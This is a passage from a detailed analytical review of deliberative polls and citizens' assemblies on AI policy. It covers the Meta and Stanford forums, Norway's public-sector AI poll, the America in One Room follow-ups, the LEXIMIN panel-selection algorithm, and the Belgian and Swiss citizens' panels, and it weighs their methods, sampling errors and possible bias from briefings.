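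Of the 207 participants, 118 discussed AI and the other 89, the control group, discussed carbon capture and storage. Arnesen reports in *Enhancing public sector AI* that the event lasted five hours and used Stanford's software and its automated moderator. Because both groups deliberated, people unwilling to spend a day talking to strangers online were missing from both, which removes the main weakness of the Meta forum's comparison. However, the participants who discussed AI reported knowing slightly more about it at the start than the control group did.

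The project's supplementary material, *Knowledge and Support for Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (2024), gives average support on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral.

| Use of AI | AI group before | AI group after | Control group before | Control group after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settling refugees | 4.28 | 5.22 | 4.19 | 4.26 |
| Sick-leave meetings | 4.32 | 5.17 | 4.00 | 4.06 |
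| Parole | 3.58 | 4.49 | 3.49 | 3.42 |

The control group's views barely changed, and the researchers estimate net effects of between 0.85 and 1.00 points. Relative to the length of the scale, even the smallest is more than twice the largest American effect in the Meta forum. On parole, the deliberating group went from slightly opposed to slightly in favour. But the estimates are rough because so few people took part, and the 95% range for the largest effect runs from about 0.4 to 1.6.

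Arnesen and colleagues emphasise that support rose after people learned more. Participants reported knowing more about AI and about how the authorities currently make these decisions, but they were not tested. Because the researchers varied which event people attended rather than how much they learned, the extra support could have come from the information, from the other people in the group, or from hearing experts discuss AI as a normal tool of government.

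Recruitment was also more open than in the Meta forum. The researchers drew 24,001 names at random from the national population registry, so people did not need to belong to a survey panel. Fewer than 1% took part. Using official records, the researchers could compare participants with everyone who did not take part, which few pollsters can do. The two groups were similar in gender, income and place of birth. But 61% of participants had a higher education, compared with 36% of the others, and 81% had voted in the last national election, compared with 69%.

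Weighting the results by age, gender and county made almost no difference, but none of the three corrects for education, where the sample differed most from the population. The records also contain no opinions about AI, so they can't show whether the sample was representative in Fishkin's second sense. Low turnout is a wider problem. *Er norsk offentlig sektor klar for KI-revolusjonen?*, the page of fAIrgov, the research project behind the poll, describes a separate experiment in which people were more willing to attend when the pay was higher and when organisers invited participants at random.

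### Polls on AI agents and on a state law

Stanford's lab has since helped run several more polls on AI, including one in Taiwan in 2024. The table compares those held elsewhere with the two above.

| Poll | Countries | Took part | Control group | Company partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June and September 2022 | Norway | 118 on AI | 89 | None |
| October 2023 | Brazil, Germany, Spain, United States | 1,545 | 1,108 | Meta |
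| October 2024 | India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Turkey | 887 | 1,033 | Meta |
| October 2025 | United States | 202 | 273 | None named |
| October 2025 | Colorado | 52 | 67 | None named |
| November 2025 | India, United States | 503 | Not given | Cohere, DoorDash, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, PayPal |

The October 2024 forum, whose results came out in April 2025, moved from chatbots to AI agents, which carry out tasks on a person's behalf. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025) explains that the forum consisted of five separate deliberations. Each country had an average of about 177 participants, so the margin of error on any one country's percentages is at least 7 points. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* concludes that the public in these countries broadly supports "a vision for personalized AI". One of the two guiding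 questions asked how agents should provide "proactive, personalized experiences". Participants could discuss the limits of personalisation, but the question assumed that agents should offer it.

The October 2025 poll is closer to actual legislation. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* says that participants discussed proposals from Colorado's Consumer AI Act, which covers algorithms that make predictions and decisions about people, rather than chatbots. They considered AI in workplaces, healthcare and housing, consumer rights, and the legal duties of companies that build or use these systems. Officials could still have used the answers, since a policy group was recommending ways to implement the law as late as March 2026, according to Birkeland's *AI policy group makes recommendations* (2026).

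Colorado's sample of 52 is too small to measure opinion precisely. Even a random sample of that size has a margin of error of nearly 14 percentage points, compared with 7 for the national sample of 202. Small changes of opinion would also be hard to detect. In the American part of the 2023 forum, net effects became significant at about half a point on the 0 to 10 scale. If opinions vary as much in Colorado, the threshold for comparing 52 participants with 67 controls would be about 1.1 points. Only one of the 144 net effects in the 2023 forum was that large. A finding of "no significant change" in Colorado would therefore be very weak evidence that deliberation had not changed opinions.

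A month later, 503 people in India and the United States took part in a forum on AI agents that Stanford organised with six companies. Stanford FSI's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They were more open to high-risk uses with safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before the agent completes an action. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, participants also wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent. They preferred agents adapted to their culture, as long as the agents asked about their preferences instead of guessing from language or location.

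These conclusions are plausible, and the preference for disclosure matches the 2023 results. But neither summary gives percentages or separates people's views before deliberation from their views after it. "Cautious" might mean that 55% had doubts about medical agents or that 90% did, and a regulator would treat those results differently.

### Does the briefing persuade people?

A sceptic could object that these events are a slow form of persuasion. Participants spend hours with material that the organisers chose, and then tend to like AI more. In the 2023 forum, the share who thought AI had a positive impact rose from 50% to 54% in the United States, 56% to 61% in Germany, 66% to 75% in Spain and 78% to 82% in Brazil. In Norway, support rose for all three uses of AI. Companies that sell AI were also partners in three of the polls.

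The organisers reply that they designed the process to prevent this. In 2023, the advisory committee vetted the briefing, every proposal came with arguments on both sides, and participants put their own questions to "panels of competing experts", as Fishkin calls them in Stanford CDDRL's *Navigating the Future of AI*. An automated moderator treats every group the same way and expresses no opinions. For the 2025 forum on agents, academics and non-profits such as the Center for Democracy and Technology checked the briefing for balance and accuracy. Meta says its partnerships with outside organisations reduce bias.

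Several results also count against the idea that the forum was an advertisement. The clearest shift was against collecting data without telling people, a practice a company might well prefer. The share who agreed that chatbots reproduce the biases in their training data rose by 12 points in the United States and 11 in Spain. The Research Council of Norway, not an AI company, funded the Norwegian poll, yet opinion there shifted in favour of AI at least as clearly as in Meta's forum.

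Other changes were more convenient for Meta. The share of American participants who wanted a chatbot to say that it was a bot every time it answered a question fell from 34% before the event to 19% afterwards. In Spain it fell from 22% to 6%. The net shift towards less frequent reminders was significant in both countries. Participants may have realised that constant reminders would be annoying, but a company selling a chatbot could have made the same argument.

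A control group does not answer the objection. Subtracting its change in opinion from the participants' change removes the effect of the news and of answering the questionnaire twice, but leaves the effect of the whole event, including any slant in the briefing or the choice of experts.

Chang and colleagues report no control-group figure for the share who think AI has a positive impact, so some of the rise may be unrelated to the forum. Some may also come from using chatbots. The share of American participants who had tried ChatGPT or a similar chatbot rose from 60% to 71% between the two questionnaires, and people who try one and find it useful may think better of AI even without a briefing.

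Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx provide some indirect evidence on the briefing in *DeliberationBench* (2026). They recruited 4,088 Americans online and randomly assigned most of them to discuss one of twelve policy topics with one of six AI models. The rest talked to a chatbot about travel. Six of the topics, covering 34 proposals, came from the American part of the 2023 forum. People who discussed these proposals with a chatbot tended to shift their views in the same directions as the forum's participants had, while people who talked about travel did not.

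People who never saw the 2023 briefing moved the same way, which suggests that a slanted briefing was not the only cause of that year's shifts. This supports the organisers, but not decisively. AI companies, including Meta, built all six chatbots, and the proposals concerned how chatbots should behave, so both processes could share a bias. The models may also have learned from published accounts of the forum. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that someone still has to choose what goes into a briefing, and that nobody can do so from a neutral position.

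A more direct test would vary the briefing. Organisers could ask supporters of a rule to write one version and critics to write another, check both for accuracy, and assign groups to them at random. If the groups ended up with similar views, the choice of briefing would matter little, but a gap of, say, 15 points would mean that no single poll could show what an informed public thinks. Testing parts of a deliberative poll separately is feasible, and *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* cites two experiments on other subjects that do so.

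Safeguards on the briefing also do not cover the agenda. Meta chose the four countries for the 2023 forum, and the guiding question was which principles should govern how generative AI engages with users. Someone who thought Meta should not release such chatbots at all, or that a regulator should decide, had no proposal to vote for. Revel and Pénigaud's criticism that organisers decide the options in advance is especially strong when an organiser also makes the product.

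Outside reviewers may be less independent than they seem. In 2023, the advisory committee that vetted the briefing also supplied many of the experts, so an argument its members overlooked could be missing from both the briefing and the experts' answers. In 2025, the Collective Intelligence Project helped vet the briefing for the forum on agents. It was also an adviser to the project, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*. Neither arrangement proves bias. Letting a critic of the sponsors add a few proposals would be a simple improvement.

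### Who stays away from an AI moderator?

Automated moderation makes large deliberative polls affordable, since nobody has to train and pay a moderator for every group of ten or so people. It may also affect who takes part. In *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) surveyed 1,850 people in Germany, using quotas to match the adult population. Each respondent read short descriptions of six out of twelve tasks involved in running a deliberation, such as summarising arguments, checking facts and dealing with disruptive participants. The survey randomly attributed three of the six to a human and three to AI.

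After each description, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch asked how interested the respondent would be in joining such a session. They also asked how good the session was likely to be, including whether it would be fair and whether people like the respondent would find it hard to be heard. Respondents were less interested in sessions run by AI and expected them to be worse. Because the tasks were otherwise identical, the difference must come from the mention of AI. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch call this difference the "AI penalty". It was larger among people who saw AI as risky and smaller among those who saw it as beneficial to society or tended to think of it as humanlike.

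This would matter for any deliberation, but especially for one about AI. An AI moderator could deter the people most worried about AI from taking part, which would create the correlation in Meng's formula.

Suppose half of the people invited to a poll are worried about AI, and 80% of them support a licensing rule, compared with 40% of everyone else. True support is then 60%. If 40% of both groups attend, support at the start of the poll will also be 60%. If the mention of an AI moderator cuts attendance among the worried to 30%, they will make up only 43% of the room, and support at the start will be 57%. The three-point error is small, but it always favours the side that is more comfortable with AI, and weighting by age or education would not remove it. Each discussion group would also have fewer worried people, so the others would hear less from them.

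The study measured interest in a hypothetical session rather than attendance at a real one, and many people who express interest never turn up. Software that manages a queue of speakers also may not put people off as much as AI that summarises what they said. The effect on a real poll would depend on what organisers mention in the invitation. They could measure it by offering a human moderator to a random half of the people they invite, then comparing the two groups' turnout and the first questionnaires of those who come.

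## America in One Room: how long deliberated opinions last

Published results from the Meta forum and the Norwegian poll compare people's opinions before and after discussion. A government writing rules that will last for years would also want to know whether people keep their new opinions. The best evidence comes from America in One Room, a series of deliberative polls that Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and its partners have run in the United States since 2019, mainly on subjects other than AI.

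### The 2019 weekend

In September 2019, 523 registered voters spent a long weekend at a hotel in Dallas discussing immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports that NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, recruited them from a probability-based panel and also recruited a control group of 844. Participants stayed in the same moderated group of about 13 all weekend and rated 47 proposals from 0 to 10 before and after the event.

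On 26 of the proposals, most Republicans and most Democrats started on opposite sides of the scale, with at least 15% of each party at the far end of its side. By the end of the weekend, the parties' average positions had moved significantly closer on 20 of the 26. Some changes were as large as 40 percentage points, among Republicans on the toughest immigration proposals and among Democrats on the most ambitious plans for redistribution. The control group's opinions hardly changed.

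### Ten months later

In July 2020, the researchers re-interviewed 491 of the 523 participants. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) averaged each person's answers on the 26 divisive proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative).

| Subject | Before | End of weekend | Ten months later | Share of the shift that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
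| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 | 29% |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 | 16% |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 | 13% |
| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 | 96% |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 | None |
| All 26 proposals | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 | 33% |

The three largest shifts had mostly disappeared. Health care looks like an exception, but the COVID-19 pandemic had started by then and could have changed people's views on it whether or not they had attended the event in Dallas. When Fishkin and colleagues compared participants with the control group, the lasting effects on policy opinions appeared to "wash out".

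They argue that this does not undermine a deliberative poll as a form of consultation, because its purpose is to find out what people think while the arguments are fresh. Afterwards, memories fade and people return to their usual friends and news sources. That is a good defence if participants went back to their old opinions because they forgot the arguments. But some may have gone along with a friendly group in Dallas and stopped once they were home, in which case their answers that weekend partly reflected the setting. Confidential questionnaires make this less likely but don't rule it out. Researchers could test for this by checking whether the people who still remember the arguments are the ones who kept their new opinions.

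Either way, a politician who adopts a policy because a deliberative poll favoured it cannot count on the participants' support a year later, let alone the support of people who never took part.

A later poll in the series had more encouraging results. In June 2023, more than 500 people discussed election rules online, and the organisers questioned them again about three months afterwards. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *America in One Room* follow-up report gives these levels of agreement:

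| Position | Before | End of event | Three months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore voting rights to people with felony convictions when they leave prison | 50% | 65% | 58% |
| Oppose letting party representatives challenge voters' eligibility | 49% | 72% | 59% |
| Audit a random sample of ballots | 57% | 64% | 64% |
| Make each state's chief electoral officer non-partisan | 49% | 54% | 54% |
| Use ranked-choice voting in congressional primaries | 44% | 53% | 49% |

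On these five positions, between 43% and 100% of the shift remained. But the report covers only policy changes that were still significant after three months, compared with the control group, so readers can't tell from it what share of all the changes lasted. The shorter gap, the subject and the absence of a presidential campaign like that of 2020 may also have helped the shifts last.

### Voting and political interest

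The 2019 participants' votes seemed to change more than their policy opinions. In October 2020, they preferred Joe Biden to Donald Trump by 59.5% to 31.3%, compared with 44.6% to 40.8% in the control group. Participants were also more likely to say they would vote.

Fishkin and colleagues attribute this to a "civic awakening". Participants followed the campaign more closely than the control group and were more likely to think their political opinions were worth listening to. More of them also knew which party controlled each house of Congress. They had not gained this knowledge by the end of the weekend, so they probably picked it up later by paying more attention to politics.

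The weekend probably caused only part of the gap in voting. Participants were already about a third of a point more liberal than the control group on the policy score before they arrived. They were also better educated, and the share of Republicans among them was 5 percentage points lower. To account for these differences, the researchers used the control group to predict participants' votes from their characteristics in 2019. The predictions were close for most participants but underestimated support for Biden among those with policy scores between 3 and 5, which suggests that the weekend affected some people near the middle.

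The researchers also estimated how much of the effect came from people changing their policy opinions over the weekend. These changes raised the probability of voting for Biden by about 2 percentage points overall and 6 points among people near the middle. The raw gap in support for Biden was 15 points, so most of it must have come from other effects of the event or from differences that existed beforehand.

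Greater interest in politics may be a good reason to hold deliberative polls, but it does not show that the polls measure stable opinions. The "lasting effects" that organisers announce may be on policy opinions or on something else, such as interest in politics.

### How drop-out can flatter the result

People who enjoyed an event or still agree with its conclusions may be more willing to answer a follow-up survey, which would make changes in opinion look more lasting than they are. Suppose a weekend event raises support for a rule from 50% to 60% among 500 people. A year later, 400 of them respond, and 58% of those are in favour, which suggests that most of the increase has lasted. If support among the 100 who did not respond has fallen to 40%, support across all 500 is about 54%, and more than half of the increase has gone.

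This was a small risk in the July 2020 follow-up, because only 32 participants were missing. If 60% of respondents supported a proposal and all 32 missing participants opposed it, support would still be 56%. By October, 60 participants and 134 members of the control group were missing. The differences between the two groups in education, party and starting opinions stayed about the same, which is reassuring. But the researchers measured those characteristics in 2019, so this comparison can't show whether people who later changed their minds were more likely to drop out. The 2023 follow-up report gives no response rate, which makes its results harder to judge.

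### A stable average can hide unstable people

All of these figures are averages, and an average can stay the same while many individuals change their minds. Suppose researchers ask 300 people twice whether AI models should need a licence:

| | Support later | Oppose later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported at first | 130 | 50 | 180 |
| Opposed at first | 50 | 70 | 120 |
| Total | 180 | 120 | 300 |

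Support is 60% both times, although 100 people, a third of the group, have switched sides. A pollster who questioned a new sample each time would see no change.

The switching could mean that 100 people found reasons to change their minds, or that 200 people have no real view and answer at random, since half of them would switch by chance. In the second case, only the other 100 have a real opinion, and 80 of them support licences. A third interview would help tell these explanations apart, because people who answer at random would keep switching at the same rate, while people who had settled on a new opinion would not.

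A stable average may be enough for a government that wants to know the overall level of support, but it doesn't show that people have made up their minds. Follow-up reports should therefore include a table like this one for each important proposal, as well as the averages.

### Do groups follow the confident or drift to extremes?

A more basic objection is that group discussion may distort opinions. Confident or privileged people may dominate, and groups that lean one way may talk themselves into a more extreme position. Sunstein (2000) explains that as a group starts to agree, its members can become reluctant to mention information that contradicts the emerging consensus, so everyone hears a biased set of arguments.

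Researchers have looked for these distortions in 21 deliberative polls, with 372 small groups and 139 policy issues. They put all opinions on a scale from 0 to 1 and calculated, for each group and issue:

drift to the extreme = S × (group average after − group average before)

Here S is +1 if the group started above the midpoint of 0.5 and −1 if it started below. A group that moves from 0.6 to 0.7 scores +0.1, and one that moves from 0.6 to 0.5 scores −0.1. To measure domination, the researchers replaced S with a number that is +1 if the more advantaged members started above the group's average and −1 if they started below it. A positive result means that the group moved toward the views of its men, or of its better-educated or richer members.

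Neither distortion occurred in most cases. Groups became more extreme in only 45% of cases, and the average drift was −0.022, a slight move towards the middle. Groups moved towards their advantaged members in slightly fewer than half of cases. Members' opinions became more alike in about 60%, but the average effect was tiny. These effects were small even though the average person moved by 0.2, a fifth of the whole scale.

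This is strong evidence against the claim that discussion always pushes groups to extremes. The evidence on domination is weaker, because gender, education and income are poor measures of confidence. A persuasive speaker with little education could sway a whole group without producing a positive score. The test also cannot detect a slanted briefing, which might move every group in the same direction whatever its starting point.

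The results may not apply to other formats. Deliberative polls assign people to groups at random, discourage shows of hands and do not ask groups to agree on anything. All three probably reduce the pressure to conform. A citizens' assembly has to agree on recommendations, so it lacks at least one of these protections.

### Online groups without a human moderator

The 2019 groups met in person with trained moderators, while most of the AI polls used Stanford's online platform. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) describes the platform's automated moderator in more detail. Each speaker normally gets 45 seconds. Some of the prompts to quiet participants mention the argument from the briefing that the group has discussed least. The group votes on when to move to the next proposal, but the software moves it on if the discussion runs 20%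 over its allotted time.

A 2021 poll in the series, described in *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* by Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, tested whether this kind of discussion has similar effects. In the poll, 962 Americans discussed climate and energy in 104 online groups. Their answers changed significantly on 66 of 72 questions, and the parties moved closer together, as they had in Dallas. A year later, participants who considered climate change important were more likely to want Democrats to control Congress, a link that was almost absent in the control group. As in 2019, the event seems to have had a lasting effect on how people connected issues to their votes.

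But the two polls covered different subjects in different years, so they can't be compared directly. Randomly assigning people to different formats is a better test. Gelauff and colleagues report on a trial in Finland that assigned people to meet in person with a human moderator, to meet by video with a human moderator, or to use the Stanford platform without a human moderator. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three. A trial in Nepal, using an audio-only version, had mostly the same result.

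Online polls therefore seem a reasonable and cheaper way to measure considered opinion. Gelauff and colleagues, who helped to build the platform, acknowledge that it has not reproduced the mutual understanding people gain over meals and coffee breaks. It also excludes some people who lack computer skills or a quiet room. Even if online and in-person events shift opinions by similar amounts, the shifts may not last equally long.

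### AI opinions can change for good reasons

Gelauff and colleagues list 54 large deliberations held on the platform up to December 2025, eleven of them at least partly about AI. The list includes dates, topics and attendance, but not whether organisers re-interviewed anyone months later. The before-and-after figures from Meta's 2023 forum and the Norwegian poll cannot show whether changes in opinion lasted. For now, the follow-ups to America in One Room are the closest substitute for long-term data on deliberated opinions about AI.

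Deliberated opinions about AI might last longer or fade sooner than these results suggest. Americans had heard their parties argue about immigration for years, so participants had familiar positions to return to after the weekend. Many people have no such position on AI licences. They might keep the first one they form, or drop it as soon as they hear a new argument.

AI is also changing. The topics on Stanford's platform moved from generative AI in 2023 to AI agents in 2024, and included "frontier AI", meaning the most advanced systems, by November 2025. Someone who saw no need to license a chatbot that only answers questions could reasonably want a licence for one that can spend a user's money. That change of opinion would not mean the original measurement was wrong.

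As in the analysis of the Meta forum, subtracting the control group's change can separate the effect of deliberation from the effect of outside events. Suppose participants' support for licences rises from 50% to 62% over a weekend, then reaches 70% a year later, after a serious accident. In the control group, support stays at 50% over the weekend and is 58% a year later. Support is still 12 points higher among participants than in the control group, so the effect of deliberation has lasted, and the accident has added 8 points in both groups.

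In every interview, organisers could also ask about the most capable AI system available that day and about a second system, whose abilities and limits they would describe in the same words each time. If people change their answers only about the most capable system, they are probably reacting to changes in the technology. If they also change their answers about the second system, without new evidence about systems of that kind, the original result was probably unreliable.

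## Citizens' assemblies: the Belgian panel on AI

In early 2024, Belgium's foreign ministry brought together 60 Belgians for a citizens' assembly on AI, which it called a "citizen panel". At the time, Belgium held the rotating presidency of the EU Council, where national ministers negotiate EU laws.

### Three weekends in Brussels

The ministry asked members how they saw the future development of AI in Europe, what risks and opportunities it would bring, and what European governments and companies should focus on over the next five years. The organisers wanted a broad vision rather than detailed recommendations because technical details would soon be out of date, as the Belgian Presidency of the Council of the European Union (2024) explains in its report on the panel, *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU*. EU negotiators had also agreed on the AI Act, the EU's main law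 on AI, two months before the panel first met.

In February, members saw demonstrations of 15 uses of AI, in areas such as health care and defence, and experts answered questions the members had prepared. In March, they discussed themes they had chosen themselves, including work, climate and the media. In April, another group of experts criticised their draft. The members then finished the text and voted almost unanimously for each of its nine "key messages".

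The panel's members wanted AI to help workers without replacing them, and a person to be involved throughout any high-risk decision made with AI, not only at the end. They also wanted the EU to take account of AI's environmental footprint, lead the way on global agreements and help several European AI companies to grow. They disagreed most clearly with existing law on deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio made with AI. Members were surprised to learn that the AI Act treats deepfakes as low risk, and asked for them to be classed as high risk. On taxation and economic power, they admitted they had not reached a fully developed view, and suggested a separate panel.

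The members presented their report to politicians on 25 May. The Belgian prime minister said the results could feed into EU policies, according to *Citizen's panel on AI issues*, a web page from the foreign ministry (FPS Foreign Affairs). Dragoș Tudorache, a member of the European Parliament, said the AI Act already covered some proposals, while others, such as those on education, were new. The reception was warm, but neither of the ministry's two accounts of the event mentions a reasoned reply to each message, which the OECD's model process requires.

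### How the lottery works

The organisers used the usual two-stage lottery. They posted 16,200 letters to people drawn at random from a commercial database of three million residents, about a quarter of the population. Of those invited, 1,170 (7.2%) volunteered. Another page by FPS Foreign Affairs gives 1,070, but the organisers' response rate matches the higher figure. A research company then drew 60 of the volunteers by lot, within quotas for language, region, age, sex, socioeconomic situation, origin and eligibility to vote in European elections. All 60 came to the first weekend, and three dropped out later.

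The organisers set the quotas to over-represent young people, many of whom were about to vote in a European election for the first time. Of the 60 members, 23 were aged 16 to 24.

Quotas complicate the second draw. Graduates, for example, volunteer more often than others, so each graduate must have a lower chance of selection for the panel to match the population. When several quotas apply at once, a careless method can leave some volunteers with almost no chance of selection. Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021) designed an algorithm called LEXIMIN to prevent this, described in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies*. Assembly organisers in several countries have adopted LEXIMIN, but the Belgian organisers do not name the algorithm they used.

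Suppose a two-person panel must have one woman and one man, and one graduate and one non-graduate. The pair must then be either a female graduate and a male non-graduate, or a female non-graduate and a male graduate. An organiser could toss a coin to choose between these two kinds of pair, then pick the individuals at random. The table shows each volunteer's chance of selection under that method and under LEXIMIN.

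| Volunteers | Number | Coin toss | LEXIMIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female graduates | 8 | 6.25% | 10% |
| Male non-graduates | 2 | 25% | 40% |
| Female non-graduates | 2 | 25% | 10% |
| Male graduates | 2 | 25% | 10% |

LEXIMIN uses the first kind of pair 80% of the time, which raises the smallest chance from 6.25% to 10%. Any other split would give someone a chance below 10%. If several solutions have the same smallest chance, the algorithm picks the one with the highest second-smallest chance, and so on.

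A real assembly has far too many possible panels to list, so the algorithm starts with a few that meet the quotas and finds the fairest lottery among them. It keeps adding whichever panel would improve fairness most until no addition helps, then uses the resulting lottery to draw the final panel at random.

Flanigan and colleagues tested LEXIMIN on data from ten real assemblies. In one, 404 people volunteered for 40 places, so an equal lottery without quotas would have given each a 9.9% chance of selection. A widely used older method gave at least one volunteer a chance of 0.11% or less, while LEXIMIN gave everyone at least a 4.7% chance.

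### What quotas miss

LEXIMIN makes the lottery fairer only among people who volunteered. Quotas can correct for differences between these volunteers and the 93% of invited Belgians who did not volunteer, but only on traits that the organisers measured.

Quotas for age, region and social class can still leave a panel more interested in AI than the public is. Suppose 30% of people in every age group, region and class are keenly interested in AI, and that they are five times as likely as others to volunteer. About 68% of the volunteers in every category will then be keen, so about 68% of the panel will be too, whatever mix the quotas require.

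The Belgian members rated their interest in AI at 4.2 out of 5 on average before they started. The organisers did not ask the public the same question, so the score does not prove that the members were more interested than the public, but it is what self-selection would produce.

Figures from a more recent assembly show how few people may respond to an invitation. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes how the centre, part of a Swiss university, brought together 40 people from French-speaking Switzerland for four days in November 2025. The organisers had written to 7,000 randomly chosen people, of whom 734 completed a questionnaire and 177 said they were willing and available to attend.

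| | Answered the survey | Volunteered | Took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 734 | 177 | 40 |
| University-level education | 44.0% | 49.2% | 37.5% |
| On the political right (8 to 10 on a 0 to 10 scale) | 11.2% | 6.8% | 8.1% |

Volunteers were better educated and less right-wing than survey respondents. The selection process had targets for both traits, and the final panel was less educated than the respondents and still less right-wing, but by a smaller margin. Only a tenth of those invited had responded to the survey, though, and the organisers suspect that the technical subject put off people who felt they knew little about AI.

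Choosing a panel more randomly makes it a little more representative on unmeasured traits. In *Maximally Random Sortition*, De Azevedo and Gölz (2026) took 86 real lotteries, removed one set of quotas at a time, such as those for age, and calculated how often the resulting panel would still meet them. The LEXIMIN algorithm often had no chance of doing so, because it draws from a small set of panels. An algorithm that gave every valid panel an equal chance did better, but it still chooses only from the volunteers, so it cannot remove a bias they all share.

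A better solution is to ask about interest in AI and attitudes to it on the reply form, then set quotas based on a good survey of the general public. The organisers of two British citizens' juries on patient data did something similar when they selected jurors partly by their views on privacy. Such quotas would still not correct for traits the form didn't ask about.

### What 60 people can measure

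Even if the 60 Belgians had been a perfect random sample, their votes would be weak evidence of national opinion. On an evenly split question, the margin of error for 60 people is about 13 percentage points. At least 38 of them would have to support a proposal before one could be reasonably confident that most Belgians did. The smallest deliberative polls on AI have the same problem, but the larger ones have smaller margins of error, as well as control groups.

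The formula does not apply to the near-unanimous votes, though they look much stronger. It assumes that people answer independently, and these members had spent three weekends persuading one another and adjusting the text until nearly everyone could accept it. One member abstained on a message he agreed with, because he felt he had been unable to contribute much to the debate.

Small panels are better at finding concerns than at counting supporters. If 5% of the population holds a particular worry, a random group of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one person who shares it, and a random group of 26 has a 74% chance. The Norwegian Board of Technology's *Citizen Workshop* (2025) describes a 26-person workshop on AI in public services, where the margin of error on a vote would have been about 19 points.

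Defenders of assemblies can reply that votes are irrelevant because assemblies produce reasoned recommendations, which a minister can judge on their merits however many people made them. For example, the Belgian panel argued that deepfakes can destroy reputations, distort elections and make people distrust even reliable sources, and those reasons would be just as good if six people had written them.

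Judging the panel's reasons includes checking whether they are accurate. *Belgian Citizens' Panel on AI* (Davies, 2024) reports that people at the closing event discussed whether the AI Act already classed some political uses of deepfakes as high risk. If it did, the panel's proposal was partly unnecessary.

The reply also weakens the case for holding an assembly. If only the reasons matter, an assembly has no more authority than a good essay, and its members needn't be chosen by lottery. Governments hold assemblies to learn what ordinary people would recommend after studying a subject, and any answer to that is a claim about the public.

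An assembly's agenda can also differ from the public's. In the Swiss survey, people chose up to two priorities for national AI policy. Preventing unemployment and supporting workers received 9% of the choices, compared with 36% for privacy and personal data. Yet the world of work became one of the assembly's five main issues. Members may have learned that the problem was more serious than they thought, or the group may have had different concerns from the start.

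### Did the organisers steer the panel?

Petit and Oleart (2026), who observed all three weekends of the Belgian panel, argue in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* that its design favoured existing policy. They think the questions took the development of AI for granted, which left members little room to oppose it. The organisers provided no initial briefing because they did not want to impose a frame. Petit and Oleart think this gave more influence to the demonstrations and to a reading list that included a book by Microsoft's president. More than 40 experts took part, mostly from research, consulting and business, and the two researchers found no critics from trade unions or digital rights groups among them. The seven-person oversight committee included someone from Microsoft.

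Their most serious observation is that the organisers changed the mix of experts for the final weekend because they thought members had been very critical of AI in the early sessions and wanted to "re-balance" this. During the panel, members' average trust in AI rose from 2.6 to 3.8 out of 5, and their agreement that AI threatens employment fell from 2.9 to 1.5. The Belgian Presidency of the Council of the European Union presents such changes as evidence that panels transform their members. Without a control group or a second panel that heard different experts, nobody can tell how much of the change came from the choice of speakers. The Swiss members also reported a more favourable view of AI at the end, so the late change of experts in Brussels is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

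Petit and Oleart overstate how closely the results match industry's interests. They write that the panel paid little attention to environmental effects, but one of the nine messages addresses them and proposes financial penalties for uses of AI that fail an assessment. Members also called the power of a few large AI companies a possible danger to democracy. The criticism of the questions is stronger, because none of the nine messages calls for a general slowdown in AI development, although a large majority of Americans supported slowing the most advanced systems when Fathom's survey raised the idea.

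### Would a second panel agree?

The Belgian organisers ran only one panel, so we cannot tell how much their results depended on which 60 people the lottery picked. On a yes-or-no vote, two perfect random samples of 60 could differ by up to 18 percentage points through chance alone. Written recommendations might vary more than votes, because one persuasive member can put an idea on the agenda, or less, because everyone hears the same experts.

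Two British citizens' juries used a better design. The Jefferson Center, an American non-profit that organises such juries, ran them with a British partner in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019. In each city, 18 jurors spent five days considering how much it matters that an AI system can explain its decisions, even if this makes it less accurate. The process was identical in both cities, so any difference in the results had to come from the jurors, the place or chance. But two groups of 18 can differ by about 33 percentage points by chance, so comparing them can reveal only very large disagreements.

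Davies thought many of the Belgian messages resembled the findings of the People's Panel on AI, held in Britain in November 2023, but this was an informal judgement by someone whose organisation had run the British panel. The Belgian and Swiss reports can be compared more closely, since both groups had a broad remit and chose their own themes.

| Subject | Belgian panel, 2024 | Swiss assembly, 2025 |
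|---|---|---|
| Job losses | Consider taxing profits from AI and paying a universal basic income | Tax providers whose AI causes lasting job losses |
| Telling human work from AI work | Label what AI makes | Label what humans make |
| Artists' rights | Require payment or permission when AI uses their work | Let authors refuse to have AI use their work |
| Oversight | A European working group to monitor the AI Act | A new federal office for AI |

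The two groups shared many worries, and both wanted AI to serve people rather than replace them, but they often disagreed on the remedy. For instance, both wanted people to be able to tell human work from AI work. One group wanted to label AI content, which puts the burden on AI users, while the other wanted to label human content, which puts it on artists and writers. Their shared worries are some evidence of what the public fears, but a government drafting a labelling rule would get opposite advice from the two groups.

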